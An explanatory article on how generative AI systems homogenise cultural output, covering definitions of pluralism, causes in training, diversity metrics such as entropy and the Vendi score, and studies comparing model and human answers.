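# Requiring AI-Generated Culture to Be Diverse: Outputs, Representation and Personalisation

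## What a pluralism requirement asks of an AI system

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, music or speech on request, and much of what people request is cultural content, such as stories, images, jokes, songs and advice on how to behave at a funeral. A few companies build the models behind most of these systems, so a pattern in one model's output can appear in the work of millions of people. Researchers call the resulting drift towards sameness homogenisation. A pluralism requirement is a rule, technical standard or contract term meant to counter this drift by obliging a system to give varied outputs, to represent cultures and values outside the mainstream, or both. The duty can fall on the developer, which trains the model, or on the deployer, which offers users a product built on it.

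The request "write a wedding scene" names no country, religion or century, so almost any wedding would satisfy it. In early 2023 the ethnologist Anders Kristian Munk asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for pictures of a wedding and described the results in Anthropology News. They showed a couple on a lawn among trees, the bride in a white gown and the groom in a suit, and rarely included a building. Hindu, Jewish and Muslim weddings appeared when Munk asked for them by name, but they were not the default. Later image models have a similar default. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Ismaila and colleagues, 2025) compared five families of them and found that prompts naming no country, including "bride and groom", produced nearly the same pictures as prompts naming the United States.

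### Where the variety could be

Whether the answers to the wedding request are diverse depends on where one looks for the differences.

- Within one answer: the reply could hold several short openings, say a Punjabi wedding, a registry office in Leeds and a Greek village square, or a single scene in which two families' customs meet.
- Over repeated answers: one person asks ten times and gets ten different weddings, or the same lawn ten times.
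- Between users: a person in Lagos and a person in Lima type the same words and get different scenes.
- Between competing products: someone bored with one company's weddings tries another company's system and finds something else there.

A product can have within-user diversity without between-user diversity. If it showed every user the same ten weddings, each person would see a fair amount of variety, but everyone would see the same things. If it instead always showed one user a Catholic wedding and another a Shinto wedding, only someone comparing the two accounts would notice any variety. Sameness between products is the hardest kind for a single company to fix. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty companies to name a tree in one word, up to eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". A user who switched to another company's model would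 usually get the same answer.

Output diversity, at any of these levels, is only how much outputs differ from one another. Representation is whether a particular group appears in them in a form its members would recognise. Twenty wedding scenes set on a beach, in a barn, in a castle and on a ski slope, some comic and some sad, can be diverse yet represent only one tradition if they all have the white gown, the rings and the best man. A system that answered every request with the same Tamil Hindu wedding, correct down to the order of the rites, would represent that group well but have no output diversity.

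AI outputs can include many cultures and still represent them poorly. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had a small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The national symbols varied, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for Israel and Palestine, but the plot was mostly the same: someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving tradition, usually with a community event. These stories would satisfy a requirement to cover every country, but Norwegians might still object that the symbols reflect how outsiders see Norway. The stories mention fjords, as in *Frozen*, where a local might think of bridges and salmon farms. Similarly, in an image described in VentureBeat's *Meta's image generator has a problem with some mixed-race couples and friends*, an Asian bride wore what looked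 like a cross between a Chinese qipao and a Japanese kimono, a dress that belongs to neither tradition.

### Why models settle on common forms

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and the model then writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, trace homogenisation to training text that over-represents dominant languages and cultures, and to prediction itself, which favours likely continuations over unusual ones.

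The point about uneven text is hard to dispute. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a roadmap for pluralism in AI, qualifies the point about prediction. The training objective rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, so a good predictor, left to write freely, should produce Hindu weddings about as often as its training text does. Uneven data can explain which wedding comes up most, but they explain much less well why the others almost never appear.

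Two observations support this. Munk searched the data behind Stable Diffusion and found weddings far more varied in dress and setting than the ones the model generated. Hindu dress was dominant in the results for the query "a marriage ceremony". Parikh checked whether the answer that models gave most often in each category was also, of all the words they offered, the most common in ordinary text. This was true in only 14 of 96 categories. When asked to name a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time, although "potato" is a more common word.

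Something else is at work, and the usual suspect is what developers do next. They teach the raw predictor to follow instructions by showing it example answers (instruction tuning). Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers, pool the verdicts into a single score, and train the model to produce answers that score well. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard mathematics of this last step:

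new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β stands for how strongly the training pushes the model towards higher scores. Because the score sits in an exponent, small gaps in score can produce large gaps in output. Suppose a model starts out writing white-gown and red-sari weddings equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the white gown. The usual way of turning votes into scores makes the gap the natural logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. With β at 1, the model writes the white gown 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β at 10 the share is 88%, and with β at 20 it is 98%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when groups' preferences conflict, the model produces the majority's favourite at a rate far above the share of people who prefer it.

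Raters also systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. A wedding scene that resembles many others therefore has an advantage before anyone considers whose wedding it is. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that raters' own standpoints also influence the values a model learns.

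This account is probably right but incomplete, because the narrowing does not seem to start with ratings. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed two open model families through training and found that their answers were already strikingly similar after instruction tuning, before any ratings were used. They then took a base model, trained only to predict text, and taught it the form of a metaphor with examples unrelated to time. When asked for metaphors about time, it favoured rivers. After they added an example in which time is a sandwich, 48% of the answers still used a river. They conclude that the preference was there from the start and that later training exposes and strengthens it.

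The training data also affect how varied a model's output is. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that two versions of one model lost variety at different stages, depending on the examples each had learned from. Models do not always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports models whose output was more varied than the human text they were supposed to match.

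Some of the lost variety isn't worth recovering because it consisted of wrong answers, as Karouzos and colleagues show for tasks such as mathematics. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the raw predictor's more than 97% of the time, although the finished models' stories were more formulaic. That score gives a developer little reason to think anything went wrong.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

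A requirement has to say what a better system would do, and there is more than one candidate. Sorensen and colleagues define three.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A system is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question contains all the reasonable answers, as a list or a synthesis. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant numbers of people would agree with it. For the wedding request, such a system would reply with several short scenes from different traditions.

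The definition fits only loosely here, since nobody can list every reasonable wedding scene. It works better for advice on customs, such as who should pay for the wedding, where one reply can present the bride's family, the groom's family and the couple as possible answers. Somebody still has to decide which answers count as reasonable. If they decide badly, the system gives fringe views the same standing as well-supported ones, known as false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has as one remedy.

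A system has steerable pluralism if, when a user specifies a perspective or a group, its response faithfully reflects it. A user who asks for a wedding scene "in Dhaka, with a Bangladeshi family" should get a Bangladeshi wedding. South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) found that image models returned Indian objects when prompts named Bangladeshi or Pakistani ones. A broad label also invites stereotypes, since "a Bangladeshi wedding" covers rich and poor, city and village, Muslim and Hindu. Steerability doesn't help when the user types only "write a wedding scene", so people whose weddings are not the default have to ask for them every time.

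Training a model towards a narrow default can make it worse at following instructions to depart from that default. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions that each had two defensible answers. The models soon favoured that side by default. With more training, they also got worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side, mostly because they lost the ability to identify which answer belonged to it; refusals accounted for little of the decline. The effect may well be weaker in commercial models, which learn from many signals at once, but developers cannot assume that a model with a narrow default can still produce the alternatives when asked.

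A system has distributional pluralism, with respect to a given population, if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. Over ten thousand wedding requests, each kind of wedding would appear in proportion to its share of the reference set, the human data used for comparison. Choosing the population is difficult because India's weddings, the world's and those of the product's paying customers would give three very different mixes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose preferences define success, because a system can match a national average and still misrepresent the groups within it. They also distinguish pluralism from personalisation, because predicting what one user likes is not evidence that a system represents the disagreements among many.

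Distributional pluralism can leave small groups nearly invisible. If a people's ceremonies make up one wedding in ten thousand, a perfectly proportional system will write about them in one of every ten thousand replies about weddings. That may not satisfy a legislator who wants to protect non-dominant values, those with little weight in the training data or the market. Overton pluralism would include the rare ceremony in every reply, provided it counts as reasonable. A single system cannot do both for the same request, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two may conflict.

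None of the three definitions addresses sameness between products. Companies that all matched the same population would all offer the same mix of weddings. The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry (2025) addresses this problem by proposing "multiplicity" as a principle of AI governance, under which systems would show users that other options and narratives exist, or at least alert them to it. Part of the proposal concerns the design of individual products, and another part calls for a market with enough different models for users to get a second opinion.

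### Why people want a requirement, and why others doubt it

Supporters of a pluralism requirement have different concerns. Rettberg and Wigers worry about cultural survival, because people around the world increasingly write with AI tools, and local and national identities depend on stories that do not all follow one plot. Some people whose cultures the models get wrong care most about fair recognition, and participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, described the Western default as a harm in itself. Shur-Ofry adds concerns about democratic debate and the formation of collective memory. Sourati and colleagues are concerned with creativity and with the ability of groups to solve problems when their members think differently.

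Critics can object that shared conventions are useful. A vague request needs some default, as a few participants in *Back to the Communities* accepted, though they did not want it always to be Western. Dierking and colleagues also consider a narrow default reasonable if the user can override it, much as an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. Munk questions whether anyone wants to make art with a system that has no standpoint. Critics can also object that more variety means more mistakes on questions with one right answer, and that users may not want it. A couple planning a white wedding, for example, may not want to read about other kinds first. Finally, a government with the power to require that certain cultures appear in stories has to decide which groups count as cultures, and it may go on to decide how the stories portray them.

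## Measuring how varied a set of outputs is

Counting was enough to show that 95% of one-word answers named the oak. Most cultural content is harder to compare, because two wedding scenes can tell the same story in different words, or describe different traditions in nearly the same words. To measure variety, researchers choose prompts, sample many answers to each, decide which answers count as different, compute a score and compare it with a baseline. Their choices at every step affect the result, so a pluralism requirement that specified only the score would leave the other choices to whoever ran the test.

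### Prompts and samples

Measuring variety requires prompts with many good answers, unlike "What is the capital of France?" *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started with 37,426 English queries that people had sent to a chatbot, used a model to pick out 26,070 with more than one valid answer, and ran its main tests on 100 that people had checked. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 user prompts in a similar way and added 100 written by its research team, such as "Tell me a riddle". It also removed duplicates from the same internet address, because a few heavy users had skewed the prompts towards topics such as anime.

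The topic of a prompt can greatly affect how varied the answers are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked fifteen models for metaphors about twelve topics and had another model sort samples of the answers by their main idea. The most common idea appeared in about 72% of the metaphors about change but only 23% of those about nature. A company that chose its own test prompts could therefore improve its score without changing its model. The wording of a prompt can also affect how varied the answers seem. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, deleted instructions such as "write in bullet points" from their prompts because these would make any set of answers look alike.

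The next step is to ask each question many times. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. Jiang and colleagues took 50 answers per prompt from each model, and Zhang and colleagues took ten, both at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues regard this setting as the best case for diversity, because most services by default either lower the temperature or exclude the least likely words.

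Samples of different sizes are hard to compare because a larger sample will usually contain more rare ideas. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) had 50 answers from each model but only about three from people. Counting distinct phrases as a share of all phrases would have made the models look repetitive simply because longer texts reuse more phrases. They instead averaged over pairs of answers, which avoids this bias.

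### What counts as different

The crudest method compares words. An n-gram is a run of n words, and n-gram diversity is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number. Suppose a model gives the metaphor "Time is a river" twice. The two answers contain eight words, four of them distinct, so the single-word score is 0.5. If the second answer is "Hours flow like water", all eight words are distinct and the score rises to 1, although the idea is the same. If the second answer is "Time is a thief", the idea is new but only five words are distinct, so the score is 0.625, lower than for the paraphrase. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that word-level measures capture only surface variation.

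Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. One of their two scores is the number of answers among ten that are different by this definition. To apply the definition at scale, they judged 1,000 pairs and trained a classifier on those judgements. The classifier agreed with human judgement on 79% of a further 100 pairs.

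For cultural content, the definition depends heavily on the reader. Someone who has never been to a Hindu wedding may gain little from a second scene with different rites, while a Tamil or Bengali reader may recognise two separate traditions. The same problem arises whenever someone sorts answers into types, because the data don't settle how fine the types should be. A tester can count Hindu weddings as one type or as a dozen, and the finer division will make the same outputs look more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this about their own labels for metaphors, which count "ocean", "tide" and "river" separately.

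### Entropy and the effective number

Once every answer has a type, the tester can calculate each type's share of the answers, written pᵢ for type i. Shannon entropy, usually written H, measures how hard it is to guess the type of the next answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

It is zero if every answer has the same type, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if n types are equally common. Few people have any feel for an entropy of 0.64, so ecologists, who use the same formula for species in a forest, convert it into an effective number:

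effective number = exp(H)

This is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

Suppose a set of thirty metaphors about time has 24 that compare it to a river, three to a thief and three to a weaver. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The river contributes 0.179 to the entropy and the other two contribute 0.230 each, so H is 0.639 and the effective number, exp(H), is about 1.9. If each comparison appeared ten times, H would be ln 3 and the effective number would be exactly 3. Both sets contain three kinds of metaphor, but the first is only about as varied as a set split evenly between two.

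An effective number near 2 can be misleading on its own, because a reader might imagine two similarly popular metaphors when one accounts for 80% of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read it together with the share of the most common type.

Their real data show that the effective number depends heavily on what counts as one answer. Roughly 80% of 750 responses about time used a river, yet the effective number was 6.23 because 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and each one counted. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Offering several options is roughly what Overton pluralism means, so anyone designing a test has to state whether variety within one answer counts towards the score.

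The exponential of entropy is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. For the shares 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a plain count of types gives 3, exp(H) gives 1.9, and 1/Σpᵢ², which depends mostly on the common types, gives 1.5. A legislator worried that rare ceremonies will disappear altogether might prefer the plain count, while one worried about what most users encounter would find 1/Σpᵢ² more useful.

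### Scores based on similarity

The effective number does not measure how different the types are from each other. If a set contains a river and a thief, replacing the thief with a tide leaves the number unchanged, although a tide is much more similar to a river. Researchers usually use embeddings to account for this similarity.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a trained model produces for a text. The model learns to give texts with similar meanings lists that point in similar directions, if one thinks of each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, zᵢ and zⱼ, measures how closely the arrows line up:

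cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) = (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides by the lengths of the arrows. The answer is 1 for arrows with the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. For n answers, the mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average over every pair:

c̄ = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

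A high value means that the answers resemble one another.

Rao's quadratic entropy, or Q, approaches the matter from the other side. It is the average dissimilarity of two answers drawn at random, where dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity between types i and j:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

If each answer is its own type and dissimilarity is 1 minus the cosine, Q equals (1 − c̄) × (n − 1)/n, so the two scores carry the same information. Q has the practical advantage that, when several models contribute equally many answers, the pool's Q is exactly the average Q within each model plus a part due to differences between the models. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this split with two forests that have the same fifty tree species. Every plot in one forest has all fifty and each plot in the other has only one, so a total for the whole forest would not distinguish them. In the pool of answers they studied, the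 average within a model was about 0.19 and the total about 0.34, which leaves about 0.15 for differences between models. The same split would also separate within-user from between-user diversity.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to similarities. They put the similarity of every pair of answers into a square table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide it by the number of answers, n. They then calculate the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, which are never negative and add up to 1. Each one can be thought of as the share of the variation that lies along one independent direction. The score has the same form as before, with eigenvalues in place of shares:

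Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If answers of the same type are identical and answers of different types have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the shares of each type and the Vendi score equals the effective number. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers.

The table shows all five scores for the thirty metaphors. For simplicity, two answers with the same metaphor count as identical, and any two different metaphors have an assumed cosine similarity of 0.7.

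| Score | 24 rivers, 3 thieves, 3 weavers | 10 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| Effective number exp(H) | 1.89 | 3.00 |
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 1.45 | 1.89 |

The even mix has a Vendi score of only 1.89 because its three metaphors are fairly similar as texts. The mean cosine falls by 0.10 between the columns, which many readers would take for a small change, even though the river metaphor's share drops from 80% to a third. Friedman and Dieng point out that averages of this kind also become less sensitive as variety grows. For equally frequent types that have nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 for two types, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

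Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items built to differ in one respect at a time: the number of types, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the types were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did poorly on sentences from Wikipedia, and they advise against using it. They recommend Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, and the Vendi score as a second choice. The ranking may not hold for stories, since the test used single sentences. Mean pairwise distance also did better with one of the other embedding models they tried.

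A better formula for diversity cannot correct for a poor measure of similarity. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers and compared the ratings with embedding similarity. The correlation was 0.417 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.140 for similarity of form, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.852, but the raters rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation for meaning to 0.606.

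Embedding scores, like word-level scores, can rise without a clear increase in ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a close relative of the Vendi score rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. However, the labelling model could not place many of the new answers in any group, so the count may have left out some one-off ideas.

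### Choosing a baseline

Jiang and colleagues report that in 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Interpreting this figure requires comparing it with the similarity of another set of texts, because nothing about cosine similarity makes 0.8 the point at which variety becomes too low. The three main candidates for comparison below all use the same embedding model, but on different prompts.

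| Pairs of answers | Typical cosine | Source | What a higher score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| To unrelated prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues | The answers share a subject |
| To the same prompt, with different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues | The answers share more than the prompt and a common style |
| To the same prompt, from different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues | The answers are more alike than people's are |

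Answers to unrelated prompts make a very weak baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay about oxygen have almost nothing in common, so any two on-topic answers to the same prompt will be more alike than those two are. Jiang and colleagues describe their random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Comparing against pairs of answers with different ideas is a much more demanding test. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor written for the same prompt share a language, subject, tone and rough length, which all raise the cosine. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs were above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas. This is one reason they dispute the conclusions of *Artificial Hivemind*. When a pair that shares an idea is compared with one that doesn't, the first has the higher cosine only about 73% of the time. This baseline helps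 to detect repeated ideas, but it consists of model answers, so it cannot show whether models have a narrower range than people.

Human answers to the same prompt are the most relevant comparison for measuring homogenisation. Across 390 prompts in thirteen languages, Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.657 between different people, 0.750 between different models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model. The fairest contrast is between different people and different models, because one person can't answer the same question fifty times without remembering earlier answers. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between people and a single model on the two measures they checked.

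Even a human baseline doesn't give a threshold that works for every embedding model. With a different embedding model, the similarity between people rose from 0.657 to 0.727. A system with a score of 0.70 would thus count as more uniform than people with the first model and more varied than people with the second. A rule that set a limit of 0.70 without naming the embedding model would be close to meaningless.

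Good human answers are also hard to collect. The eight human answers per prompt in NoveltyBench came from the researchers themselves, all at one institution, who regard the result as a lower bound on human diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to gather answers from online workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. People also follow conventions. They have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that favours the comparison may be copying a human habit fairly accurately. The choice of people matters too, since wedding scenes from one town would probably be less varied than scenes from around the world.

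Sameness between products calls for a slightly different comparison. Qiu and colleagues calculate the average distance D between answers from different models, and place it on a scale between answers from one model and random pairs:

N = (D random − D between models) / (D random − D within a model)

An N of 1 means that two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs. For eighteen models, N was 0.905 when measured with embeddings but only 0.101 when measured by how answers end. A company could cite the higher figure to make its product look ordinary, or the lower one to make it look distinctive.

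### Quality, authenticity and whose culture it is

Nonsense can score as highly diverse, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score together with a separate measure of quality. Davey and colleagues found, for example, that some very small models seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque because they produced incoherent strings of characters.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two in one score:

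utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

The sum runs over k answers. uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 if it does not. The chance that the user asks for another answer is p, which is set at 0.8, so later answers count for less. Among the models tested, Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81, compared with 4.63 for Gemma 2 2B, which gave 5.66 distinct answers.

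The quality ratings in this formula come from another model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. If it has learned the raters' preference for familiar text, it will give unfamiliar traditions lower ratings, offsetting some of what including them adds to the score. Jiang and colleagues found that such models match human ratings less closely when people disagree with one another, as they often do about stories and customs.

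Authenticity is even harder to score, because none of these formulas compares an output with the tradition it depicts. The dress that was part qipao and part kimono would count as a new type of wedding dress. An invented rite adds as much to the effective number as a real one. A caricature that no member of the group would accept may add more than an accurate scene, if its exaggerations make it differ more from the other outputs.

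Models' outputs can be as varied as people's and still differ from them in content. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) used the effective number to compare how emotions are expressed by people from various cultures and by models playing the part of such people. For friendly feelings in Mexico and Chile, the Phi and Qwen models' answers were at least as varied as people's. Yet the models' answers resembled one another more than they resembled people's, except for Qwen's in its Latin American roles. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) found that countries with a larger presence in image data do not reliably have more varied images.

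The effective number depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which group has which share. A system whose wedding scenes are 80% white-gown, 10% Tamil and 10% Yoruba has an effective number of 1.9, and so does one whose scenes are 80% Tamil, 10% Yoruba and 10% white-gown.

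## How far AI narrows cultural expression

Most of the evidence on homogenisation comes from two kinds of experiment. Researchers either give models the same request many times and compare the answers, or they give an AI tool to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups write. The two kinds can produce different results. If people only asked a model to check their spelling, its repetitive answers to other requests would do little to their stories, while a model with fairly varied answers could still draw many writers towards the same few ideas. Neither kind of experiment covers a whole culture, so some researchers have studied large collections of essays, articles and scientific papers written before and after AI tools became common.

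### What models write on their own

The debate about model outputs centres on *Artificial Hivemind*. Jiang and colleagues had each model answer the same queries 50 times and found that the answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Their prompts came from a larger collection of about 26,000 queries, 58% of which asked for some kind of creative writing.

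Different companies' models also resembled one another. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models in the Qwen family, also Chinese, wrote identical mottos for a social media page about wealth and success.

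For their main illustration, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and originally reported two clusters, one of river metaphors and one of weaver metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the study in September 2026 and dispute this description. A two-dimensional plot discards most of an embedding's dimensions, and in their own sample of answers it kept only 25% to 41% of the variation.

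They also had a model read 2,150 of the original answers and label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The rest were scattered over dozens of other images. One metaphor dominates, with a long tail of rare ones, which in a way is worse than two clusters because no second metaphor is nearly as common as the first. The tail matters for increasing variety, because a different prompt may be enough to bring out more unusual metaphors if a model already produces them occasionally, while a model that never does would need retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether every model has such a tail.

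The choice of time as a topic also favoured finding similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, and on the similarity measure that Jiang and colleagues use, models' metaphors about time were on average more alike than those about any of the others.

Their other main objection is that answers with different ideas can also pass the 0.8 threshold. The table shows how often this happens. Its first row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used min-p sampling, a way of choosing words meant to add variety. The figures are at least as high with ordinary sampling.

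| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, sorted by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, sorted by a labelling model | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of repetition, because most pairs with different ideas also score that high. Pairs from one model score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the convergence remains under a much stricter comparison. Comparing against pairs with different ideas also weakens the findings about similarity between companies' models, because the least similar models in the original study, at 0.71, were no more alike than a typical pair with different ideas.

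Jiang and colleagues also tested how similar different models' answers are. They pooled all the answers to each query, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own way of answering, one model would have written all 50. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models, so eight is closer to the count for fully distinct models. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers. Identical answers are also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because people who complete the phrase "as busy as a" will often choose the same word.

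Jiang and colleagues have reworded the disputed passages. The caption for the time metaphors now describes "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional projection. Where they had called for solutions "at the model training level", they now describe training as one part of a broader approach. The measurements have held up. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. On this measure, at least, the newer models are about as repetitive as the older ones.

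### Comparisons with people

Unlike either of those teams, Davey and colleagues had human answers to compare with the models' answers in their October 2026 study of 23 models in thirteen languages. Their prompts and human answers came from a set of conversations written by volunteers. They found the most similarity among answers from the same model, less among answers from different models, and the least among answers from different people.

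Davey and colleagues deliberately compare one model with several people, because most people hear from many others but consult the same model. A user's realistic alternative to one model is therefore a range of people. A more even-handed comparison, between different models and different people, also found the models more alike in twelve of the thirteen languages. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models with incoherent output.

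Basque was the only language in which different models' answers were less alike than people's. It was also one of the three languages the models translated into worst. This fits a wider pattern in which the models that translated best into a given language tended to have the least varied output in it, compared with people. The pattern held for three different embedding models and after Davey and colleagues removed the cases in which a model often answered in the wrong language. It is a correlation, and the models that are better at a language may simply have had more training of other kinds. Still, it gives little reason to hope that better support for smaller languages will make outputs in those languages more varied, and they may become as repetitive as outputs in English.

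The thirteen languages are a poor sample of the world's cultures. Ten are European, and the sample leaves out Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Indonesian and every language of South Asia. The study also compares answers only within each language, so it shows that Japanese answers resemble one another but not whether Japanese stories are becoming more like American ones. All 23 models have weights that anyone can download, so the study did not cover the most widely used commercial systems.

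Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object. A typical chatbot scored as well as the average person or slightly better. But the chatbots' answers resembled one another far more than the people's did, which a reader could not have noticed from a single chatbot's list.

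### Several views in one answer

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) offers a less worrying explanation for repetitive answers. It suggests that a raw model gives one view at a time, while a model tuned to be an assistant puts several views into one longer answer. Ten of the tuned model's answers will look alike because each contains the same views, but a user who asks only once may see more views than the raw model would have given.

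To test this, they compared the raw and chat versions of Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended requests, including one for advice on time management. They collected five answers to each question and request from each version. On the disputed questions, the chat version's answers were about eleven times as long as the raw version's, and the word overlap between answers to the same question was 0.36, up from 0.17 for the raw version. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The raw version mostly took a side, while the chat version mostly answered "both" and did so consistently.

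Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed useful material. GPT-4 judged how much of each raw answer the chat answer covered, and how helpful the raw answer was. On the open-ended requests, raw answers containing material that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and some were not answers at all. They conclude that tuning mainly discards poor material and combines the rest. By Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, the model loses distributional pluralism and gains Overton pluralism.

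This is plausible for advice on customs. If a system gave everyone the same reply about who pays for a wedding, and that reply included all the usual answers, it would score badly on every measure of similarity between answers but serve each user quite well. A wedding scene is different because it has to be set in a particular place, and a story that tried to include every tradition would hardly work as a story. Lake and colleagues tested questions and requests for advice, and deliberately left out most writing tasks.

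Other studies suggest that this explanation applies to little creative work. Parikh's models nearly always named the oak in one-word answers, which have no room for a second view. Some of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested did combine ideas as Lake and colleagues describe, by offering a choice of metaphors about time, but most of these answers came from five of the fifteen models. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so combined answers account for hardly any of the repetition in the sample, though they do account for some of its variety.

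Length does not seem to explain the repetition either, since the gap between models and people remained when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters. This test is weaker than it looks, because an answer that covers several views may open the same way each time, with its variety coming later. Cutting also shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the human ones, so the test often compared the opening of one text with the whole of another. A better test would ask models for answers of human length.

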